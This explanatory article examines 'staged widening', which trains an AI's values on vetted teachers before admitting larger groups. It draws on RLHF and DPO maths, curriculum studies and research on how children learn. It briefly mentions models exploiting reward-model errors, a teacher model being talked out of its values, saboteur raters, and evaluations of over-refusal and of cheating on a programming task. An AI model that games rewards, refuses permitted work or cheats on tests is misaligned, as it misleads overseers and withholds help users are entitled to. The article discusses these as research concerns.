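# Staged widening of whom an AI learns values from during training

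## What staged widening is and how a model learns values

Staged widening is a method of training an AI model's values in steps. The model learns first from a small, vetted set of teachers and later from larger, less vetted groups. Before each new group is admitted, the group or the model trained on it must pass a check called the admission test. A teacher is any person, group or model whose examples, ratings or written principles shape the model's values. The model's values are its settled tendencies in what it refuses, what it treats as a good answer, and which consideration it puts first when two conflict. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

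Developers usually pool their teachers instead. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Hired raters rank a model's answers, the developer merges the rankings where several people judged the same answer (by majority rule, for instance), and a scoring model learns from the merged result. Developers who pool may still vet their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, mentions training sessions, pilot rounds and screening of candidates. But the judgments of everyone who passes the screening are combined. Suppose a developer has interviewed and tested 50 teachers and can hire 5,000 more through a website. Pooling mixes the judgments of all 5,050 into one dataset. With staged widening, the developer trains the model on the judgments of the 50, checks the result, and only then adds the 5,000, perhaps in several batches.

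How well a small first group works depends on what raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a sample of the public, to decide how the system behaves. Fifty vetted people can extend the designers' judgment, and can supply expert evidence if the developer chose them for expertise. They have little claim to authority, because on Coyne's account a group of raters gains it partly by being random or representative, and vetting makes the group less random and less representative.

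### Where teachers enter

The largest group of people a model learns from is the writers of its pretraining text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values the text implies. The paper calls these writers a "wild mix of authors", some willing and some not.

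After pretraining, the model has fewer teachers, and the developer picks them. Some write example answers for the model to imitate, and others, called raters, compare the model's answers. Other models now do much of this comparing. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B in place of human raters. One of its baselines, Constitutional AI, has a model rate answers by principles that people wrote. Whoever writes such a principle is also a teacher, and possibly a more influential one than any single rater, because one sentence can affect thousands of labels.

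A developer could stage any of these roles. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *does developmental cognitive psychology provide any hints*, suggests limiting early pretraining text to vetted sources before exposing the model to the whole internet. Its writer asks "is that really so hard?" but presents the idea as non-expert brainstorming and doesn't test it. It is hard partly because a small vetted group cannot write enough text to pretrain a model. Staging is much easier after pretraining, when the datasets are smaller and the developer can know who made them.

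### Example answers, comparisons and the reference model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual training steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the next step is to collect such comparisons.

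From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. It is often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

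The probability that A is chosen over B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance, a one-point lead gives it 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences.

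The formula has no term for the rater, so it assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that everyone who compares answers shares one underlying preference. If 70 percent of the comparisons favour A, the best fit gives A a lead of about 0.85 points, whether every rater wavers, 30 percent of raters sincerely hold a different view, or 30 percent are saboteurs. A pooled reward model cannot distinguish these cases, and much of the argument over staged widening stems from this limitation.

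The last step, preference optimization, adjusts the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Left to chase the score alone, the model can drift into text that exploits errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The model maximizes

average score − τ × KL(model ‖ reference)

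where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how much that distance costs. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/τ). An answer that the reference model gives a hundred times less often than its rival needs a score 4.6τ higher just to draw level. Whoever taught the reference model thus keeps some influence over everything that follows.

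Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It rests on a rearrangement of that optimum, in which the difference between two scores becomes

β × [log(model(A) / reference(A)) − log(model(B) / reference(B))]

with β playing the part of τ. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the developer train the language model on the comparisons directly. When training runs in stages, the choice of reference model matters a good deal. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained models on one preference dataset and then another, and at each stage they used as reference the model that the previous stage had produced, which they describe as common practice. Under staged widening, the same convention would make the second group's training start from, and pay a price for leaving, what the first group taught.

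### Ordering by difficulty, by content and by teacher

Curriculum learning originally meant raising the difficulty or diversity of training examples step by step. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term now covers almost any deliberate ordering of training data. A result about one kind of ordering is therefore easy to mistake for support for another.

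In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of answers in four stages, ordered from easy to hard. The first stage used pairs in which a model had been told to write one good answer and one bad one, so the difference was plain. The two middle stages paired an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad or deliberately good one, and the last paired two ordinary answers, which are hard to tell apart. They then trained language models against these reward models and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of the untrained base model. For LLaMA-3-8B on harmlessness, the easy-to-hard order won 93 percent of comparisons, shuffled stages 86 percent and the reversed order 80 percent. Conventional training without a curriculum won 88 percent, more than either the shuffled or the reversed order. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that other attempts to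 order preference training by difficulty have had mixed results, with no clear benefit from sorting by prompt length, for example.

Part of the gain in Curriculum-RLAIF may come from putting reliable labels first, which is close to what staged widening recommends. In a preliminary test, LLaMA-3.3-70B labelled pairs less accurately when human raters had been unsure about them, so easy pairs are also more reliably labelled. The experiment cannot separate the effect of label reliability from the effect of starting with easy pairs.

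Aydin and colleagues want to order training content from simple to complex, starting with plain definitions of honesty, moving to historical cases of corruption, and ending with ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. This ordering is one part of a proposal they call model raising. They argue that developers now build capabilities first and add values afterwards, which makes the values easy to remove. They would instead commit the model to a set of values from the first token of pretraining. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single first-person narrator, so that *Moby Dick* becomes something "I" am reading today, and place that narrator in scripted conversations with teachers, friends and family.

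Rewriting text on that scale requires a model. Aydin and colleagues suggest that an existing model, already aligned (trained to behave as its developers intend) by ordinary means, should produce all of the student model's training data. They concede that hostile users can talk such a teacher out of its values, but argue that nobody would be trying to do so during data production, and that the student would hold the same values more deeply. They offer no experiment and describe their aim as food for thought. Unlike staged widening, their plan never adds a second teacher, so the student would inherit one model's gaps and biases without anyone else being brought in who might correct them.

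Ordering training by teacher doesn't require difficulty or content to stay fixed, and in practice all three tend to change together. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that sorting a large text collection by word frequency put more code from GitHub early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text late. The sort unintentionally changed whose writing the model saw at each stage. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes curricula for small models that start with speech addressed to children and gradually replace it with more complex text. The speech comes first because it is simple, not because its speakers are trusted, even though the sequence looks like an ordering by speaker. Developers can also order the criteria while keeping the same judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), one frozen model does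 all the judging and a new criterion is added every 100 training steps.

### The case for and the case against

The case for staging starts with the Bradley–Terry formula, which has no term for who made a judgment. In a pooled dataset, a careless or hostile teacher therefore counts as much as any other from the first step. With staging, the developer trains a model on vetted judgments before any stranger contributes. The developer can then compare a new group's ratings with that model's, limit how far the group moves it, or go back to the saved earlier version if the stage goes wrong. A small group may also be enough to start with. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with the metrics that researchers use to grade text, observes that existing reward models often beat non-expert raters and that only the best annotations improve them further. The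 case for staging is stronger if early training has lasting effects, which *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) investigates by varying when safety data enters.

One objection to staged widening is that the same anchoring preserves the first group's blind spots. Raters' culture and experience can change their judgments drastically, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* also notes, so a small group chosen for reliability may pass on a narrow set of views, which the reference-model penalty then makes harder for later groups to correct. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They selected raters to capture the diversity of human judgment, and found that this works only with a large and varied pool to draw on. The other objection is that staging may have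 the order backwards. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ordered pretraining text by quality score and found that putting the best text first did about as well as a random order, while ending on the best text helped and ending on poor text usually hurt. In supervised fine-tuning, good data at both ends worked best. Existing training recipes also save high-quality data for the end, according to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), which itself favours a point around halfway. These ordering studies measured capability rather than values, but staged widening ends with the least vetted data, and their results don't support doing that without keeping some of the first group's data in the mix.

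### What direct evidence exists

No published experiment appears to test the effect of widening, in stages, the group of people a model learns values from, and searches of preprints up to December 2026 found none. Such a test would train one model on judgments from a vetted group and then from broader groups, train a second model on all the same judgments at once, and compare the two models' values. Three studies come close in different ways.

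The study closest in form, *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), is about reasoning skill. The researchers trained a small student model on the outputs of larger teacher models, and they treat "who teaches it" as a separate matter from what the student learns. They discard teachers that score below a threshold, which is a simple admission test, and schedule the rest from weakest to strongest while the problems get harder. Ordering both worked better than ordering only the problems or only the teachers. They explain that a small student can find it hard to imitate a very strong teacher. On the easiest fifth of a set of school mathematics problems, a student taught by a mid-sized teacher did slightly better than one taught by the largest teacher (44.0 percent correct against 43.2). Their schedule orders teachers by capability,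 whereas staged widening begins with the teachers the developer trusts most. The study shows that a teacher schedule can affect results, but not whether the one used in staged widening would.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, give a reason to doubt that order matters at all. They consider DPO and related methods, trained on one source of preferences after another, with the reference model updated each time. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, source i contributes a fixed amount fᵢ to the log-probability of each answer, and the final model satisfies

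final(answer) ∝ base(answer) × e^(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so in theory the order of the sources doesn't change the final model. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the researchers also tested this with nine sources, four families of models and three orders for each combination of sources. Changing the order never altered the models' preferences by more than twice the change caused by retraining with a new random seed. However, the sources were nine origins of prompts within a single dataset, and that dataset's own scores determined which answer was better in all of them, so they are poor stand-ins for groups of people who disagree.

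The formula also implies that pooling two groups' comparisons can give a different result from training on each group separately. Suppose 80 percent of the 50 vetted teachers prefer answer A, 80 percent of the 5,000 others prefer B, and each person makes one comparison. In the pooled dataset, about 21 percent of comparisons favour A, and the model ends up leaning towards B nearly as far as the 5,000 do. Training to the optimum on each group separately, in either order, makes the two contributions cancel and returns the model to where it began. The 50 can therefore offset the 5,000, which is useful if the larger group is trying to sabotage the model but worrying if it is the public. In practice a larger group usually brings more training steps and so more influence, but the example suggests that separating the groups could matter more than which of them goes first.

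Bhandari and colleagues did find that order mattered, though they varied the order of objectives, not teachers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured its margin on each, meaning how much more strongly than the base model it favoured the preferred answers. When helpfulness came first, later harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8 percent, from 0.731 to 0.228. When harmlessness came first, its margin fell by only 23.6 percent, from 0.925 to 0.707. The two finished models differed less than these drops did. The harmlessness-first model ended at 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness, and the helpfulness-first model at 0.609 and 0.228, which is not far from what Tamine and colleagues would predict. With a different dataset, where the safety comparisons gave a much stronger signal, the harmlessness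 margin even rose during later helpfulness training, from 14.1 to 16.9. Whether a model keeps what it learned from a first group may therefore depend on how clear and consistent that group's teaching was, and on how much the people added later disagree with it.

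## What studies of children show about learning from a few people first

Staged widening has a rough precedent in childhood. Small children spend most of their time with the few people who look after them, and learn from playmates, neighbours and strangers later. Nobody has tested the full procedure on a language model, so childhood is the closest thing to a working example. The comparison is useful only if children do learn from a few people first, and if that order helps them learn values.

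Most research on the subject distinguishes vertical transmission (learning from parents), oblique transmission (learning from other adults) and horizontal transmission (learning from peers). The terms come from mathematical models that the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began publishing in 1973. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) traces this history. Researchers define the categories differently, and some count grandparents as parents. Some count everyone up to 16 as a peer, so they would class a five-year-old copying a fifteen-year-old as horizontal transmission.

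Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, say that vertical transmission, from parents to children, stabilises a culture by preserving attitudes within families. In oblique transmission, where children learn from other adults, a community of like-minded adults tends to produce uniformity and lasting traditions, but a single teacher or celebrity with a large audience can change a culture quickly.

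### Parents first, experts later

Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, explain why a child might start by learning from its parents even when better teachers live nearby. Learning from someone takes time, access and often that person's cooperation. Parents are close at hand and have an evolutionary interest in the child's success, and a beginner has little to gain from an expert. Henrich and Broesch therefore propose a two-stage model in which children first acquire information from their parents or household, then update it by learning from people they judge to be more skilled or knowledgeable.

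Henrich and Broesch's own fieldwork, on Yasawa Island in Fiji, bears mainly on the second stage of their model. In three villages of 100 to 250 people, interviewers asked everyone over the age of six whom they would go to with a question about fishing, growing yams or using medicinal plants. Two years earlier, the team had asked people in two of the villages who was best at these things. Villagers favoured advisers with a reputation for success, and a reputation in one field carried over to others. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* points out that this is a preference for people who seem successful, and they may not actually be. In fishing, at least, the villagers judged well. Their combined ranking of the best fishers had a correlation of 0.84 with efficiency calculated from the weights of more than 1,700 fish. But the interviews recorded whom people would ask, not whom they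 had learned from, and didn't follow anyone from the first stage to the second. Henrich and Broesch support that shift with earlier work on Fijian food taboos, which broadly fits their model.

In *Teaching and the Life History of Cultural Transmission in Fijian Villages*, Kline, Boyd and Henrich (2013) give another reason for starting with parents, one closer to the purpose of vetting. Children can learn some things only from what people say, and a speaker may have a motive to lie. Parents benefit when their children do well, so they are safer to believe. Adults in the villages reported that parents teach more than other relatives do, and that children learn the most skilled tasks later and more often from adults other than their parents. On this account, older children compare what their parents taught them with what other people do, and switch if the alternative looks better. The child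 makes that judgment, whereas in staged widening the developer makes it for the model.

Other primates show a similar sequence, which Whiten and van de Waal (2018) divide into three phases in *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*. An infant learns mostly from its mother at first, then from a widening circle of group members, some of whom know things she doesn't. If it later moves to a new group, it learns from the residents there. For a young orangutan, the first phase can last about ten years, and the mother is often the only teacher available.

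An experiment with wild vervet monkeys shows how strong the first phase can be. Researchers offered several groups two boxes of maize, one dyed pink and the other blue, and made one colour too bitter to eat. The adults learned to avoid it within three monthly trials. Four months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitter additive to infants that were just starting on solid food. Of 27 infants, 26 took the colour their group preferred. The mother of the remaining infant ranked so low that she had to feed from the other box, and her infant ate what she ate, so all 27 copied their mothers. These infants learned safely from a reliable teacher but also acquired an aversion that no longer served any purpose, and staged widening could produce both results in an AI.

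### How far field studies bear out the sequence

*When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, by McElreath and Strimling, describes the evidence that people learn from their parents as ambiguous, and later field studies have not settled the question. The best-known support comes from a 1986 study in which Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza asked Aka foragers in the Central African Republic from whom they had learned 50 skills, including foraging, sharing food and caring for infants. Whiten and van de Waal report that parents accounted for 81 percent of this learning on average. The figure relies on memory and may overstate the parents' role, as Robert Aunger pointed out, but his own data on food taboos also indicated an early phase of learning from parents.

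In *The life history of learning*, Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman (2019) use later observations comparing the Aka with neighbouring farmers. They report that Aka children learned predominantly from their parents, especially before the age of 12, while the farmers' children learned mainly from peers and other adults, and from a much younger age. Even among the Aka, young children spent only about 48 percent of their time within arm's reach of parents or other adults, well below the share of learning that people credited to parents.

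The Baka of Cameroon also come from a foraging tradition, but the findings there are quite different. Gallois, Lubbers and colleagues (2018), in *Social Networks and Knowledge Transmission Strategies among Baka Children, Southeastern Cameroon*, asked 58 children aged 5 to 16 about the hunting, gathering, fishing and farming they had done in the past day. A parent or grandparent was present in only 5.1 percent of 747 activities. Several details weaken this as evidence against the two-stage model. The children did 61.7 percent of the activities alone. Of those they did in company, 13.3 percent included a parent or grandparent and 67.9 percent involved only other children. Hunting made up 488 of the activities, and many of the hunts were short trips to check snares. The youngest children interviewed were five, by which age the first stage would be well under way. The interviews also recorded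 whom the children were with, not whom they learned from, and parents may teach a good deal at home in the evening through songs and stories.

In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) observed 59 children aged 3 to 18 in southern Ethiopia for two hours each and recorded 341 occasions on which a child learned something. Children of the Nyangatom, who herd cattle, learned more from parents and other adults, while children of the Koygu, who are traditionally hunter-gatherers, learned more from other children. This reverses the Aka contrast, in which the foragers' children relied on parents. Bira and colleagues attribute the difference partly to social values, since the Nyangatom rank people by age and expect respect for elders, while the Koygu value autonomy. Koygu women also have more children (7.3 on average, against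 5.5 among the Nyangatom), and the families live close together, so a child has more playmates to learn from.

Despite these differences, children follow a broadly similar sequence. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 58 publications on foragers in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* They found that parents introduce infants to foraging, that children then learn mostly in mixed-age playgroups, and that in adolescence adults, not necessarily the parents, teach them difficult skills such as hunting. The circle of teachers widens, but the second set is other children, who know less than the parents. Nobody selects these children for reliability, so if the sequence works, it does so without anything like an admission test between the first stage and the second.

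The sequence also depends on what people are learning. Jang and Redhead (2025) surveyed all 132 residents of a BaYaka village in the Republic of the Congo, aged 4 to 75, for *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*. Foraging skills passed mainly from older people to younger ones, and only 8 percent of those links were mutual. News about where to find food passed widely among people of similar age, and 45 percent of those links were mutual. Adults continued to learn from their elders, peers and spouses. A single order of teachers may suit some parts of a language model's training better than others, because lasting principles look more like foraging skills, while current usage and local custom look more like news about food.

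### Attitudes and norms

Foraging skills are an imperfect guide to values, but far fewer studies measure values directly. Tamariz and colleagues come closest, with a survey of 1,905 students at an Australian university (average age 21) and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. For the 582 students with at least one parent and one friend in the survey, the researchers estimated how closely students' attitudes followed their parents' when friends' attitudes were held constant, and how closely they followed their friends' when parents' attitudes were held constant. In the table, a coefficient of 0.5 for parents means that a difference of one standard deviation among parents goes with a difference of half a standard deviation among students.

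| Attitude or habit | Parents | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Politics (left to right) | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Environmentalism | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Health | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Screen use | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The students' views are clearly closer to their parents' than to their friends' only on religion. On politics, friends they met years later match their views as closely as their parents do. Grandparents were linked to the students' religiosity mostly through the parents, with 0.27 of the total coefficient of 0.33 running through them. A first group's values could similarly persist in a language model through each stage's reference model.

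None of these figures isolates the effect of teaching, however. Children share genes with their parents, and students choose friends who already agree with them. Tamariz and colleagues cite twin studies that find strong genetic influence on religiosity in adults but not in children, so a resemblance to parents at 21 may owe less to early lessons than it appears to. The survey also measured everyone's attitudes at about the same time, so it can't show whether parents mattered because they came first or because they were around longest.

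In the Ethiopian study, Bira and colleagues classed some knowledge as opaque, meaning that a learner can't see from an action what it is for. This was mostly social norms, marriage rules and gender roles, but also included a few other things such as music and medicinal plants. Learning was 15 percentage points more likely to concern opaque knowledge when it involved teaching, defined broadly to include storytelling, commands and correction, than when a child simply watched, copied or joined in. The researchers had expected children to learn opaque knowledge late in childhood, but they found no sign that its share changed with age, and people were already explaining norms to small children. In a language model's training, a comparison between two answers shows which one a rater preferred but not why. If norms depend on explanation, a small first group may be more useful for writing principles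 and reasoned examples than for ranking answers.

### How children decide whom to believe

Children judge teachers by their accuracy and don't simply defer to whoever taught them first. In laboratory experiments that Henrich and Broesch review, three- and four-year-olds kept track of who named objects correctly and who knew what tools were for, and they preferred to copy the more accurate person, even a week later. Children normally treat age as a sign of knowledge, yet they believed a child who had been accurate over an adult who had been inaccurate. Later stages of staged widening need a running record of each teacher's reliability, which preschoolers have in crude form and a reward model trained on pooled comparisons lacks.

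Children are much less selective about what they copy from a teacher they have accepted. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult opened containers for children aged three to five, mixing useful steps with pointless ones. The children could say which steps were pointless, but still copied them. One explanation is that such copying helps children learn customs whose purpose they can't see. It also means they pick up an early teacher's habits along with the lesson. Vetting teachers for accuracy would not prevent this, since the adult in the experiment did succeed in opening the containers.

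### Why a single source loses traits

Two mathematical models give more exact reasons for having several teachers and for caring about their order. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) consider a trait that a person either has or lacks, such as knowing how to crack a nut. Suppose a share x of one generation has the trait, and each young person tries to learn it from one randomly chosen adult. The attempt succeeds with probability p if the adult has the trait, and always fails otherwise. The share in the next generation is then px, and after t generations it is

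x₀ × pᵗ

where x₀ is the share at the start. Because no copying is perfect, p is less than 1 and the trait dies out. With 90 percent fidelity, a trait that everyone has at first is down to 35 percent of people after ten generations. Repeated attempts with the same adult slow the decline but can't stop it, since an adult who lacks the trait can never pass it on.

Now let each young person learn from n different adults. The chance of missing the trait every time is (1 − px)ⁿ, so the next generation's share is

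1 − (1 − px)ⁿ

When the trait is rare, this is close to npx, so the trait spreads from a small beginning if np is greater than 1, and then settles at a stable level. With two adults, any fidelity above 50 percent is enough for it to spread, and at 90 percent fidelity it settles at about 99 percent of the population. With ten adults, a fidelity of only 23 percent keeps it at 90 percent of the population.

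Choosing one very good teacher is rarely a substitute for learning from several people. Enquist and colleagues model a learner who has ten attempts to copy a trait, with 50 percent fidelity. Using all ten on one successful person would be better only if the trait made its holders more than 512 times as likely to succeed. They caution that this result concerns acquiring a trait at all, not choosing between rival versions of it, and disputes about values are often between rival versions.

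For language models, the result counts most heavily against chains in which each model learns from a single predecessor. Aydin and colleagues propose having one aligned model produce all of a student's training data, which would be the first link of such a chain. Developers can copy a finished model exactly, so the loss occurs only when they train a new one. A first group of 50 people is much safer, unless all of them lack the same value. In that case x is zero, and no number of teachers will transmit the value. The formula applies to bad traits as well as good ones, so a bad habit that a few later teachers share can become established in the same way.

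Having more teachers doesn't necessarily produce more variety. In simulations with six equally good versions of a trait, Enquist and colleagues found that populations became more uniform as each learner drew on more people, with the largest jump between one teacher and two. One version would spread by chance and crowd out the rest. A developer who adds teachers to avoid narrowing therefore can't assume that adding them will be enough to prevent it.

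### What the order of teachers changes

Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman model the order itself. Their population has five age groups: infants, younger children, older children, adults who have children of their own, and the elderly. Infants can acquire a trait only from their parents. At each later stage up to adulthood, people who still lack it get another chance, and the share who have it becomes

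x + (1 − x) × [V × P × pᵥ + (1 − V) × Q × pₕ]

Here x is the share of an age group who already have the trait, and V is the fraction of learning that comes from parents. P is the share of parents with the trait, Q is the share of peers and elders with it, and pᵥ and pₕ are the chances of learning successfully from each group. Suppose 20 percent of the age group, 60 percent of parents, and 30 percent of peers and elders have the trait, and learning from either group succeeds half the time. The share of the age group with the trait rises to about 42 percent if parents provide 80 percent of the learning, and to about 34 percent if they provide 20 percent.

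Fogarty and her co-authors ran this simulation for 5,000 steps with four schedules, starting from a population in which the trait was rare. Two schedules followed the patterns observed among the Aka and the farmers. In the other two, children began learning from peers and other adults either very late or very early. Relying on parents for longer gave the trait an advantage, because parents have had more rounds to learn it and so are more likely to have it than the average person a child meets.

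In this model, starting with parents helps only because they are better informed than the crowd, and it would do harm if they were worse informed. The model therefore supports staged widening only to the extent that vetting finds better teachers. The equation also has no term for forgetting, so it can't show whether later teachers would erase what earlier ones taught. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson argue that people abandon traits and pick them up again, so a trait's success depends on how long people keep it as well as how easily it spreads. Later training also makes language models lose some of what they have learned, as Bhandari and colleagues found with helpfulness.

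### Where the comparison with childhood breaks down

The two-stage model works best when a learner can see who is doing better. A Fijian villager can see the size of a neighbour's catch, but no similar measure shows who balances honesty and kindness well. A learner updating values in the second stage therefore has to rely on people's reputations or on how many people hold a value. The experiments on preschoolers have the same limitation, because they tested trust on questions with one correct answer.

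Parents are also an odd model for a vetted group, since nobody vets them. According to Kline and colleagues, parents are trustworthy because they have a stake in the child's future. A hired rater has no such stake in a language model, and a saboteur wants the model to turn out badly. Screening would have to make up for that missing stake, even though the developer can see only part of the motives of the people it screens.

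Children also contribute to their own learning. Bira and colleagues found that children started most of the episodes of learning from adults that they observed, by going over to see what a parent was doing. Hunger, the desire for company and other people's disapproval also correct children when a lesson turns out to be wrong. Children discover things alone, too. Enquist and colleagues calculate that if each child learns from one parent and copying succeeds 90 percent of the time, a trait can stay at 90 percent of the population only if 47 percent of those who failed to learn it from the parent discover it themselves. Some of the apparent success of learning from very few people may therefore be the child's own work. A language model in ordinary training doesn't choose its teachers and has no needs like hunger to correct it when they mislead it, so the developer or later teachers have to correct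 what the first group gets wrong.

Children also learn from a few people before they learn from the crowd, whereas a language model learns from the crowd first, in pretraining, before any vetted teacher has written an example. The model's vetted teachers are therefore less like parents than like the residents in Whiten and van de Waal's third phase, from whom a newcomer picks up local knowledge after growing up somewhere else.

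## Whether early teachers have a lasting effect on a model

Staged widening is worthwhile only if what the first group teaches survives later training but can still be corrected. The developer gains nothing from vetting those teachers if later data erases what they taught, but the model permanently keeps their mistakes if no later data can change it. Researchers have observed both persistence and erasure, though always in experiments designed for other purposes.

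### How quickly fine-tuning sets a model's opinions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record. The researchers trained four models (Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion) and measured their opinions throughout training, not only at the end. To choose the questions, they started with 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries and kept those that called for a judgment. They sorted these into 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and took 50 from each, or 550 in all.

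At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates over each topic. They checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three averages over a training phase. Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the average comes close to its peak or low point. Stance is a narrow measure of values, since a model's opinion on immigration reveals little about what it does when honesty and kindness conflict.

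Supervised fine-tuning changed opinions fast, even with datasets that nobody had assembled to teach opinions. When Llama-3 3B was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within about 9 percent of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by another OpenAI model, it became more supportive of immigration by 0.15 and more neutral by only 0.01. This difference matches the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Most of the neutral WildChat answers that the researchers sampled were refusals, so models trained on WildChat seem to have picked up GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer.

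Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference optimization on two widely used datasets with three methods. PPO has the model generate answers, scores them with a reward model and penalizes distance from the reference model. DPO learns directly from comparisons between answers. SimPO uses no reference model and mostly stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The researchers describe the resulting changes as minimal, but some were larger than that suggests. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, the latter about 70 percent of the shift they treat as dramatic in supervised fine-tuning. Their results show that preference optimization usually shifted opinions less than supervised fine-tuning did, but could still change them.

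### Preference data that did change opinions

The chosen and rejected answers in those two datasets mostly differ in style and length, and seldom in stance. To test pairs that do differ in stance, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one where the supporting answer was always the chosen one and one where the opposing answer was. The table gives the change in the rewarded stance for Llama-3 3B, after supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. The first number in each cell is for rewarded support and the second for rewarded opposition.

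| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.43 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| Climate change | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

With DPO, a later group that clearly disagrees with the first can overturn most of what the first group taught the model. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens opinions the model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards other opinions. Their figures for abortion don't fit this claim well, because a mostly neutral model moved almost completely to whichever side the data rewarded.

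They attribute PPO's stability to the reference-model penalty, but two details weaken that explanation. Their learning rate for DPO was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so DPO may have moved the model further partly because it took bigger steps. PPO also moved the models trained on Alpaca, whose opposition to progressive economic policies rose by 0.54 when the data rewarded opposition. The published drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca are identical in every cell, probably because of a copying error, so these figures are evidence about one model at most.

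Anyone using the paper to choose β, which controls how strongly training holds a model to its reference, should also be careful. For PPO, Bhatia and colleagues give the usual account, in which a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. For DPO, they say the reverse and report an experiment that they read as confirming it. This conflicts with the standard DPO formula, in which one answer scores two points more than another when the log-odds between them move 2/β away from the reference model's. That is a change of 20 when β is 0.1 and 2 when β is 1. By this reasoning, a developer who wants a second group to be able to correct the first should lower β, whereas the paper's account would lead them to raise it.

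### Evidence from Gemini

Much larger models show a similar pattern. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Josh Engels and colleagues took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. They compared these models with the released ones, which had also been through reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's own successful answers). The two kinds of model scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests, and cheating in a programming task.

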